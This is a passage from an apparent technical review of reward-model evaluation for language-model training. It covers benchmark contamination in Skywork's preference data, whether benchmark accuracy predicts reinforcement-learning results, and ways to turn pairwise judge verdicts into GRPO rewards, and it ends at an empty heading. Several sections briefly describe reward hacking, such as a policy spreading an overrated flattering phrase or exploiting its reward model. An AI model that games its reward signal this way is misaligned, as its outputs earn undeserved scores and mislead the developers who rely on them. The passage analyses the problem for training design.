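RewardBench 2 is the exception because it closely follows its predecessor. The same group built both, and designed three of the six new domains as improvements on old ones. RewardBench 2 has much less in common with PPE Preference, which is based on human votes. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) cites the Skywork paper's figure of 0.03 for the correlation between the two.

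### Where models still differ

Skywork's experimental version has the highest scores among the scalar reward models. The judge scores come from papers published up to early 2026. JudgeBench scores here weight every pair equally.

| Benchmark | Skywork-V2, experimental | Best reinforcement-learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 97.8 | 93.3 (J1-70B) |
| RM-Bench | 96.0 | 88.2 (F/S-RM-8B) |
| RMB | 89.3 | about 75 (BR-RM-14B) |
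| JudgeBench | 81.7 | 81.4 (NVIDIA) |
| RewardBench 2 | 86.5 | – |

Wizwand lists two higher scores, 93.3 on JudgeBench for a system called OpenRS and 92.1 on RewardBench 2 for an unnamed model. Neither is safe to rely on without the original papers, because the tracker is incomplete. Its best score for precise instructions on RewardBench 2 is 57.5, but Skywork's team reported 67.8 for the experimental model in 2025.

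On RM-Bench, the easy comparisons, where the correct answer has the fancier style, no longer separate models. Even Skywork's 0.6B model scores 90.3 on them, and INF-ORM scores 92.1. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the fancier style, scores in the same table range from 42.1 to 93.5, so differences in the average come mostly from the hard comparisons. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that scalar models do better on the easy comparisons and generative judges on the hard ones. As scores on the easy comparisons approach the maximum, the average therefore increasingly favors judges over the older scalar models.

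RMB's human annotators disagreed with GPT-4's labels so often that a model matching the annotators perfectly would score only in the high seventies. Skywork-V2 scores 86.4 and 89.3, and the extra points can only come from agreeing with GPT-4 where people don't.

JudgeBench is not saturated, but it has too few pairs to rank the leading models. Skywork's experimental model, NVIDIA's judge and OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort all score about 81%, each with a standard error of 2.1 points.

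Three tests still separate strong models clearly: the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, PPE Correctness (87.2 for Skywork's experimental model and 72.9 for J1-70B), and RewardBench 2, where models have the most room to improve in the precise-instruction domain.

### The Skywork 80K pairs

Skywork released a set of 80,000 preference pairs in September 2024, and models trained on it soon led RewardBench. RewardBench's first author, Nathan Lambert, then found that the set contained some of the benchmark's prompts. He described the overlap online in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, under the username natolambert. His script searched for sequences of at least seven words that appeared in both a benchmark prompt and a training prompt.

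| RewardBench section | Prompts with a match | Share of the section |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 65 | 9% |
| Reasoning | 530 | 37% |
| All | 673 | 23% |

The number of Reasoning prompts overstates the number of separate problems. It includes 297 coding prompts, with 44 to 53 in each of six programming languages, which suggests that the same 50 or so problems are repeated across languages. The other 233 are mathematics prompts.

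Lambert traced the overlap to Magpie Ultra, one of the collections in the set. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct generated its prompts using Magpie, a method that gives a language model an empty chat template so that it writes what a user might have asked. Lambert considers it likely that Meta had trained Llama on some of the overlapping prompts and that the model then reproduced them. If so, Skywork's team would not have had to copy anything from the benchmark.

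The team removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and released the rest as version 0.2. A table in *Skywork-Reward* appears to show that 673 benchmark prompts matched 5,402 training pairs in the first version, and 460 prompts matched 445 pairs in the second. If so, matches remained because the team had cleaned only one of the dataset's sources. Some of those matches may be common phrases rather than shared questions.

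The leak doesn't seem to have raised the scores. With the same settings, the 27B model went from 93.8 to 94.3 after retraining on version 0.2, and the 8B model from 92.5 to 93.1. Both changes are within the noise, but if the leaked prompts had helped, the scores should have dropped. One reason may be that only prompts leaked. Magpie Ultra had its own answers to them, so the training pairs did not reveal which answer RewardBench would mark as correct.

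The chat marker that identified rejected answers, which Chen and colleagues found while preparing data for RM-R1, also came from Magpie Ultra. The chosen answers in those pairs also typically had one turn, while the rejected ones had several. Version 0.2 fixed neither problem, because the team removed only pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench.

| Training data | Models |
|---|---|
| Version 0.1 | Skywork's original 8B and 27B reward models |
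| Version 0.2 | the same two models, retrained |
| Version 0.2 without Magpie Ultra | RM-R1, which adds other pairs |
| Version 0.2, checked and relabeled, as a starting set | Skywork-V2 |
| Skywork's pairs or close relatives, version unclear | INF-ORM, RRM, ReasonGRM |

The marker can't help a model on a benchmark, since benchmark answers don't contain it. It wastes training data in mathematics and code, where reasoning judges have their largest leads. The flaw affected the original Skywork models but not RM-R1, so comparing them favors RM-R1. A judge rewarded for correct verdicts could learn the same shortcut, so the weakness isn't specific to scalar models. RRM and ReasonGRM both trained on Skywork pairs.

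### Screening 26 million pairs

For Skywork-V2, Liu, Zeng and colleagues used Lambert's script to drop every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with the first prompt of any benchmark item. On its own, this filter cannot catch prompts of fewer than 13 words. The team later searched both prompts and answers for runs of 5 to 13 words, and used a large Qwen3 model to separate real overlaps from common phrases. They report that none of the new matches was real contamination. For the human-verified pairs, they allowed no overlap.

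Neither check would reliably catch a paraphrase. Zhilin Wang adds that a multiple-choice question can go undetected if somebody shuffles the options or writes "a." instead of "A)". Skywork has not released the data, so outsiders can't repeat the search. Wang, who works on competing reward models at NVIDIA, finds it suspicious that one model leads on benchmarks that barely correlate with each other.

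Wang devised an indirect test. The prompts in JudgeBench's knowledge section include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK", which helps software extract the answer but doesn't affect which answer is right. Wang removed the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, then scored the 154 pairs again. A model that had learned what JudgeBench items look like should lose more accuracy from this change than one that hadn't.

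| Skywork model | Original | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B, experimental | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The experimental model loses 21 pairs and ends up below the standard version. Wang concludes that the experimental model is substantially more overfitted to this section than the others, though he calls the test imperfect and says it doesn't prove contamination.

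The version 0.1 model is a useful control because it is unlikely to have learned JudgeBench's format. Skywork released its training data in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench appeared. The model still loses 5.5 points, which suggests that the edit itself makes the pairs harder, perhaps because the repeated letters make an answer easier to spot. The standard Llama-based Skywork-V2 loses slightly less, so the test gives no sign that it had learned this format. The test does cast doubt on the experimental model's scores. It covers only 154 pairs from one benchmark, so it can't rule out contamination in the standard model's scores on the other six.

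Wang also suspects that Llama 3.1 had already seen some benchmark material, because the Llama-based model beats the Qwen-based one by 13.4 points on RM-Bench. That figure comes from the experimental model, which was trained on 14 million more pairs. For models trained on the same pairs, the gap is 10.2 points, which is still large and unexplained.

If there was leakage into Skywork's data, it would favor the scalar side of most comparisons made since July 2025.

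### Questions from the same sources

J1's training data includes 5,000 prompts from MATH, a public set of competition problems that is also the source of one of the five parts of PPE Correctness. J1-70B improves most over its base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on that part, where the score rises 12.9 points, from 73.1 to 86.0. The gain is 4.7 points on GPQA (61.2 to 65.9) and averages about 5.8 points across the four parts other than MATH.

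MATH has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. If J1 used only the training problems and PPE only the test problems, they share a type of problem but no questions. If both drew at random from all 12,500, about 40% of PPE's MATH questions would also be in J1's training data. Nobody seems to have compared the two sets of questions, so we know only that they come from the same distribution and might overlap.

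Exposure to MATH prompts alone does not seem to explain J1's gain. EvalPlanner was trained on the same prompts, yet its 8B version got worse on PPE's MATH questions and its 70B version gained less than J1-70B. Still, training on similar problems gives J1 an advantage over a scalar model without that training. Excluding the MATH questions reduces J1-70B's lead over DeepSeek-BTRM on PPE Correctness from 6.2 points to about 4.5.

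Base models may also have been trained on RM-Bench's prompts, which come from public sets that include AlpacaEval, HumanEval, MATH and XSTest (a safety test). All four were public by 2023, before Meta and Alibaba released the base models of today's judges. Lambert found evidence of such exposure in Llama-3.1-405B, which apparently reproduced mathematics and coding prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark that draws on some of the same sets.

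A base model that has memorized a question may also have memorized its solution. That should help a reasoning judge most, since it often solves the problem before comparing the answers. But memorization is not enough to make a good reward model. Skywork's first 8B model and its Llama-based successor have the same base, yet the first scores 71.8 on RM-Bench and the successor scores 92.8.

JudgeBench had better protection at first. Two of its sources, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, keep adding new questions that existing models can't have trained on. But JudgeBench fixed its own selection in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 came out in 2025, so they could have trained on the questions. A scalar model built on Llama 3.1 is less likely to have trained on the most recent ones. Any such exposure would favor recent judges over the 2024 scalar models they are compared with, but it would not favor F/S-RM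 over the Skywork models that are also built on Qwen3.

### New prompts in RewardBench 2

If a reward model and the policy trained with it are both tested on public questions, such as those in MATH, their scores may agree partly because both models had seen the questions. Malik and colleagues therefore relied mostly on unreleased human prompts, and they found no overlap between their prompts and twenty widely used evaluations.

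Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The new format is harder in itself, because a model must beat three wrong answers instead of one, so the drop doesn't mean that contamination had inflated the old scores by 20 points. Skywork's 27B model picks the right answer in 94.3% of the old pairs. If it had the same chance of beating each of three wrong answers, and the three results were independent, it would beat all of them 83.9% of the time (0.943³), but it scores 75.3. The format could therefore account for up to ten of the 19 points it loses, and harder or unfamiliar questions could account for the rest.

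Malik and colleagues found a hint that developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. Scores on the old and new versions agree less closely for outside models than for models the team trained itself. They describe this as possible "metric capture".

| Model | Kind | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
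| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | generative, with criteria | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | scalar | 78.2 | 79.8 | 49.1 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | prompted | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| INF-ORM-70B | scalar | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
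| GPT-4.1 | prompted | 72.3 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted | 67.7 | 65.3 | 46.9 | 53.4 | 88.1 | 83.1 | 69.7 |

Neither kind of model is better at everything. INF-ORM, a scalar model from 2024, ties on average with Claude Opus 4 from 2025. Scalar models lead in safety and focus, while Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best mathematics score in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 27.7 points lower than Flash in mathematics, probably because of the prompt or the way the software parsed its answers, since Pro is the larger and generally stronger model.

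The Skywork paper gives no RewardBench 2 scores for RM-R1, J1 or DeepSeek-GRM, the judges at the center of the debate, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* tests its judge on the first RewardBench instead. J1 might do well in the focus domain, where the rejected answers respond to an altered prompt, much like those in J1's training data. RM-R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough GPUs could run it on RewardBench 2. The benchmark's prompts have been public since June 2025, and each new round of training data makes it harder to rule out that a model has seen them.

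## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a better-trained policy

Even a benchmark with correct labels and unseen prompts tests only how well a reward model ranks finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model picks one of N answers without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, its scores change the policy, which then generates different answers for the reward model to score. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts results well for best-of-N sampling but poorly for reinforcement learning, and most later studies of language models have also found that benchmark accuracy predicts training results only weakly.

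### Why training is harder to predict

Suppose a reward model overrates answers that contain a certain flattering phrase, and the policy uses the phrase in one answer out of 1,000. In best-of-16 sampling, only 1.6% of prompts will have a candidate with the phrase, so the error does little damage. A benchmark whose answers come from other models may not contain the phrase at all. But during reinforcement learning, the policy writes many thousands of answers. Those with the phrase get high scores, so the algorithm makes the phrase more likely, which leads to more undeserved reward. The phrase could eventually appear in most answers.

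A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^H different texts of length H, so no training set can cover everything a policy might write. Pan and colleagues point out that even a small rewording produces a text the reward model has probably never seen, which helps explain why its scores can shift when an answer's meaning stays the same.

### PPE's test with human voters

The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the result. That is too expensive to repeat for every new reward model, so in 2024 Frick and colleagues did it once, to find cheaper measurements that predict the outcome. They trained policies with different reward models and had people compare the policies' answers on a crowdsourced platform. They checked which of 12 metrics, measured across 12 domains, best matched people's preferences. They describe the resulting benchmark, PPE, as the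 first reward-model benchmark explicitly linked to human preferences after training.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that this validation was limited because its policies learned by DPO from a fixed set of data. The reward models never had to score answers that a policy had learned to write to get high scores from them. In that respect the test was closer to best-of-N than to reinforcement learning.

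### RewardBench 2's two experiments

Malik and colleagues tested the two uses separately. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had received only supervised training. The prompts came from seven evaluations covering mathematics, code, factual recall, instruction following and general chat. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the selected answers. Factuality was the benchmark's most predictive domain. Focus and ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven evaluations tests those skills directly.

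A correlation of 0.87 across models that range from poor to excellent shows that the benchmark is a reasonable guide to best-of-N performance, but it doesn't guarantee that the higher-scoring of two leading models will pick better answers.

The second experiment used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. In PPO, a critic network predicts the score, and training raises the probability of tokens that led to better scores than predicted and lowers it for the rest. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tasks.

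The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained by DPO on the preference data behind many of the reward models scored 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, provided they suited the policy. Since a gap of almost 19 points made little difference, there is not much reason to expect a visible effect from the one- to three-point leads that papers on judges often report.

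Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did badly because they were mismatched with the policy. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage from the policy, for example when Malik and colleagues built it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model and Tulu 3 8B SFT share the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Performance also fell when the prompts didn't match, as when a reward model trained only on Skywork's pairs scored answers to Tulu prompts. The gap remained when the team repeated the runs with mismatched lineages using a weaker KL penalty.

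Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise developers to use a leading reward model's recipe on a model from their own policy's lineage, rather than download the finished reward model. In their abstract, they describe the benchmark as highly correlated with downstream performance, which is fair for the best-of-N results but not for the PPO results.

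Two features of the PPO experiment limit what we can conclude from it about judges. All 17 reward models had to share the policy's tokenizer, and they appear to be scalar models, so the lineage effect may not apply to a judge that reads the answer as text and writes a verdict. The reported scores also come from each run's best intermediate checkpoint, so they would not show a decline if a policy improved and then learned to exploit its reward model.

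### Best-of-N with reinforcement-learned judges

*Reward Reasoning Model* has the clearest best-of-N comparison between a reinforcement-learned judge and a scalar model. For each question, every selector chose from the same 32 candidate answers, taken from PPE. The judges and GPT-4o compared answers two at a time in a knockout tournament. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

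| Selector | Average | MATH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 77.4 | 89.8 | 61.1 | 81.3 |
| RRM-7B | 66.8 | 82.0 | 49.2 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 56.0 | 56.9 | 46.3 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (scalar) | 55.8 | 56.3 | 44.0 | 67.0 |

The 7B judge beats a scalar model nearly four times its size by 11 points, mostly because of a 25.7-point lead on MATH. According to *Reward Reasoning Model*, only the 32B judge trained on pairs built from questions with known answers. So the 7B judge's skill in mathematics probably comes largely from its base model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason.

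The judges have a large advantage here, but the scalar model they were compared with is weak at mathematics, and the comparison predates Skywork-V2. All three question sets also have answer keys. On RMB's best-of-N lists, which cover everyday requests, even the smallest Skywork-V2 model did better than RM-R1.

The choice of judge matters less when most of the candidates are good. Given eight candidates per MATH question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialized in mathematics, RRM-7B picked a correct answer 88.2% of the time and RRM-32B 90.0%. That gap is 1.8 points, compared with 7.8 points on PPE's MATH candidates. Comparing all 28 possible pairs, instead of the seven in a knockout, raised each judge's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

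### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical reason why accuracy alone can't predict the result of training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO also depend on how far apart the scores are for the answers that the policy is likely to write. The relevant quantity is the reward variance for a prompt x:

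Var = E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄(x) )² ]

Here y is an answer sampled from the policy and r̄(x) is the average score of such answers. Take a policy that can give four answers, and two reward models that both use the full range from −1 to 1:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
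| D (gibberish) | almost 0 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

The accurate model ranks all six pairs correctly, while the less accurate model makes one mistake, ranking C above B. But the accurate model gives nearly the same score to everything except gibberish, which the policy never writes. The variance of its scores on the policy's outputs is therefore 0.000056, compared with 0.146 for the less accurate model.

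In the simplest kind of policy gradient, the push on an answer equals its probability times how far its score exceeds the average. For answer A, that is 0.2 × (1 − 0.988) = 0.0024 with the accurate model and 0.2 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.152 with the less accurate one. When the pushes on B and C are included, the policy's true reward at first rises about 28 times as fast with the less accurate model.

The spacing doesn't matter for best-of-N. The accurate model always picks the best candidate, while the other picks C over B whenever A is missing. Razin and colleagues prove both points in general. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate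 the model is.

They tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The scalar model ArmoRM served as the true reward. Five reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

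| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlations are partly due to the squeezed model, which the team designed to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

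For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward under such models leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, so accuracy still matters as protection against reward hacking. High variance doesn't ensure the largest gain in true reward either. Among four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest variance for every policy tested, and policies trained with it gained the most on its own scores but not on ArmoRM's.

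Variance also depends on the policy, because the same reward model may separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all. In Razin and colleagues' experiments with public models, the best reward model changed from one policy to the next. This dependence may partly explain the lineage effect in RewardBench 2's PPO runs.

### Judges that grade in whole numbers

These experiments used only scalar models, but the argument applies to any score, and particularly to the integer grades given by judges such as DeepSeek-GRM and the pointwise version of J1. A judge with about ten grades often gives two different answers the same score, which a scalar model almost never does. J1-70B tied on 13.7% of PPE Correctness pairs, even though each pair has one right and one wrong answer. Eight answers that one policy writes to the same prompt are likely to be more alike than the two answers in one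 of those pairs.

If each of eight answers independently has a 90% chance of getting an 8 and a 10% chance of getting a 7, all eight will get the same grade 43% of the time. The grades in those groups have zero variance, so the policy learns nothing from them. A benchmark wouldn't reveal this problem if its pairs differ more in quality than the policy's answers do.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which helps when grades differ slightly but not when they tie exactly. In the four-answer example, this would remove most of the accurate model's disadvantage, since A would be 1.6 standard deviations above the average instead of 2.0. But the division also amplifies noise. If seven answers get an 8 and one gets a 7, the 7 ends up 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, just as a 1 would. If that 7 came only from randomness in the judge's sampling, the policy is pushed strongly by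 noise. Averaging several grades per answer makes ties rarer and reduces the noise, but multiplies the computation.

### Which measurements predict training

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. They again used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward, although ArmoRM scores only 66.5 on RewardBench 2. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The trends were similar when they used a different model for the true reward, had a GPT judge compare the policies, or measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

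Their explanation is that ranking errors are not all equally harmful. If the policy's answers average 0.6, and the reward model gives a good answer 0.3 and a bad one 0.4, the order is wrong, but training generally makes both less likely. Some errors even help. When a mediocre answer is much more common than an excellent one, a policy can settle on the mediocre answer and stay there for a long time, so underrating it can speed up learning. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a "harm-aware" accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if

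r(rejected) < max( r(chosen), the policy's average score )

This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. With only 13 reward models, correlations of that size are hard to tell from zero.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims to predict policy performance better than two rival benchmarks. Its rank correlation with PPO results is 0.37, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for the rivals, but its correlation with best-of-N results is only 0.26. After rounding, all these values are multiples of 1/35, which fits a ranking of six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study can't show that any of the three benchmarks predicts training results.

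In robotics, by contrast, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of vision-language reward models and the results of reinforcement learning in simulated tasks. It measures accuracy by the average error in the predicted reward, which reflects the spacing of the scores as well as their order. This may be why its measure predicts better, though a simulator that supplies exact rewards also makes the problem easier to study.

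Lai and colleagues propose checking a judge's written reasoning as well as its verdict. A judge may correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained against that judge could learn to add bullet points. The team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's reasoning matched it. Their F-Score is the share of pairs on which the verdict is correct and the reasoning matches.

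Across the judges used for training, the F-Score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the resulting policies, depending on the benchmark, while ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38. This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, which is about as accurate as an untrained Qwen3-14B but had a much lower F-Score and produced a policy that collapsed. For the six other judges whose policy scores the paper lists, the correlation with policy quality is 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the F-Score. The team trained two of those six to have sound reasoning by this standard. The F-Score may well be the better predictor, but seven or so judges are too few to show by how much.

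The more accurate of two judges can produce the worse policy even when the judges differ only in how long they were trained. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) saved versions of a 4B reasoning judge for creative writing during its GRPO training and used each one to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps agreed with their gold-standard judge on 79.2% of test pairs, and the one saved after 300 steps agreed on 82.3%. The gold-standard judge nevertheless rated the policy trained with the 250-step version higher.

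## Turning a judge's comparisons into rewards for training

PPO and GRPO need a number for every answer the policy writes, but most reinforcement-learned judges only pick the better of two answers. Developers therefore have to convert these verdicts into numbers. The conversion method determines how often the judge must run and can hide or magnify the judge's mistakes.

With two answers per prompt, the method of converting comparisons into rewards makes little difference. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and GRPO's normalization turns these into +1 and −1. It would do the same to any two unequal scores from a scalar model, however close. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that with groups of two, GRPO's objective depends on how often one answer beats another, not on the size of the rewards. But groups are usually larger, often eight answers per prompt, and then different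 conversion methods give different results.

### Average win rate

The most direct method compares every answer with every other answer in the group:

r(i) = (number of other answers that i beats) / (n − 1)

Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, used this rule for its pairwise judges. Suppose a policy writes four answers, and the judge's six verdicts are all consistent with the order A, B, C, D.

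| Answer | Wins | Win rate | After GRPO's normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

The average win rate is 1/2 in every group, because each comparison produces exactly one win. The training reward therefore can't show whether the policy is improving, and Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

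Win rates also ignore how far apart the answers are. If A, B and C were almost identical and D were gibberish, the rewards would still be evenly spaced. This avoids the tied grades that leave a policy with nothing to learn, but it means noise in the judge's choices always affects the rewards. If a judge flipped a coin for each comparison among eight answers, the win rates would typically have a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a perfectly consistent ranking. GRPO then rescales both sets of win rates to a standard deviation of 1.

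Ignoring how far apart the scores are can help when the scores are unreliable. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, kept the same pointwise scorer but converted its scores into win rates within each group. This greatly reduced a form of reward hacking in which the images drifted toward a dark style, probably because one inflated score has less influence on win rates. For example, if four outputs score 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 12.0, GRPO gives the last one an advantage of +1.73 and the other three negative advantages. With win rates, the last one gets only +1.34 and the second best gets +0.45. The same conversion works with a scalar reward model and needs no extra calls.

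### Verdicts that form a circle

A pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each answer then wins one of its two comparisons and gets a reward of 1/2. Every reward equals the group's mean, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. A judge that chose at random in each comparison would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time. Suppose the group also contains a fourth answer, D, that loses to all the others. A, B and C then each get 2/3 and D gets 0, so GRPO makes A, B and C more likely by the same amount.

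Circular preferences, where C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, can also affect the course of training. Suppose the policy mostly writes A. C then wins most of its comparisons and becomes more common. Once C is common, B does best, and after that A does. The policy could keep cycling without improving by any fixed standard. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that with pairwise rewards in general, GRPO's update contains a rotating part and is not the gradient of any objective. In the special case where every answer has a fixed quality, and its expected margin over another answer is the difference between their qualities, GRPO simply raises the average quality.

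Gao and colleagues mostly study rewards for diversity, where GRPO does harm by making each answer compete with the rest of its group. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with its effect on the group's total reward. A model trained this way would learn nothing from win rates, because their total never changes. It can learn from win rates only when the answers in a group compete.

### Order bias

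Suppose a judge always picks whichever answer it reads first, and the software always shows the answer with the earlier letter first. The four answers get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the same rewards as in the table above, even though the judge never compared them. Shuffling the order of each pair turns this bias into noise. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results gives each answer 1/2, so the policy correctly learns nothing, but eight answers then require 56 calls instead of 28.

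Real judges have milder versions of this problem. If the policy's answers were like the pairs in PPE Correctness, about ten of J1-8B's 28 verdicts in a group would depend on the order of the answers, as would about six of J1-70B's. The share could well be higher in practice, since eight answers from one policy tend to be similar. Rewarding J1-8B for being right in both orders reduces the share of verdicts that change with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%, and lowers single-order accuracy by less than a point.

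### Comparison with one anchor

A cheaper method compares each answer with the same reference answer, or anchor:

r(i) = 1 if i beats the anchor, 0 otherwise

Comparing eight answers with an anchor takes eight calls to the judge, or seven if the anchor is one of the eight. But a win-or-loss verdict splits the group into only two levels. An anchor whose quality falls between B and C would give our four answers 1, 1, 0 and 0, and one worse than D would give them all 1. Identical rewards like these become more common as the policy improves against a fixed anchor. If it wins 95% of the time and the results are independent, all eight answers will win on about two thirds of the prompts, and the policy will learn nothing from those prompts.

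The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that returns one of five levels, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored. The team mapped these levels to a scale from 0 to 1. For each prompt, the policy's answers always appear on the same side of the anchor. If order bias shifts all their rewards by the same amount, GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's mean, without extra calls. A very strong bias could still push every answer to the top or bottom level.

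According to the report, these verdicts worked better than two alternatives. Pointwise scores kept each group's rewards within about a quarter of the possible range. Preference logits, which reflect the model's confidence in each verdict, gave rewards close to the maximum even when the answers hardly differed.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the policy's own greedy answer as the anchor, so the anchor improves along with the policy. Their judge grades both answers in each comparison, which allows a finer ranking than wins and losses. They still found that comparing each answer with an anchor misses small differences between those answers.

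### Knockout tournaments

In a knockout, winners advance and losers drop out. Finding a champion takes n − 1 comparisons, seven for a group of eight. One simple reward is the number of wins, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, add up over M repeated tournaments and rescale:

r(i) = (wins of i − fewest wins) / (most wins − fewest wins)

The number of wins an answer gets depends on the draw. If A meets D and B meets C in the first round, A ends with two wins, B with one, and C and D with none. If A meets B first, B gets no wins even though it is the second-best answer, while C gets one for beating D. With a random draw, the two best answers meet in the first round a third of the time in groups of four and a seventh of the time in groups of eight.

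A single wrong verdict can also greatly change an answer's reward. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the best of eight answers loses its first match in a fifth of tournaments and gets the same reward as the worst. If rewards were win rates, it would get 0.8 on average.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk of a bad draw by first ranking the answers against the greedy anchor, then pairing the highest seed with the lowest. The reward depends on the final rank, which starts at 0 for the best answer:

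r(i) = 1 − rank(i) / (n − 1)

This takes 2(n − 1) comparisons, or 14 for eight answers. They run each comparison in both orders, so they call the judge 28 times, as many as it would take to compare every pair once. They also tried a double-elimination tournament, in which an answer drops out after two losses, and a Swiss system, which keeps every answer in and repeatedly pairs answers with the same record.

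### Fitted ratings

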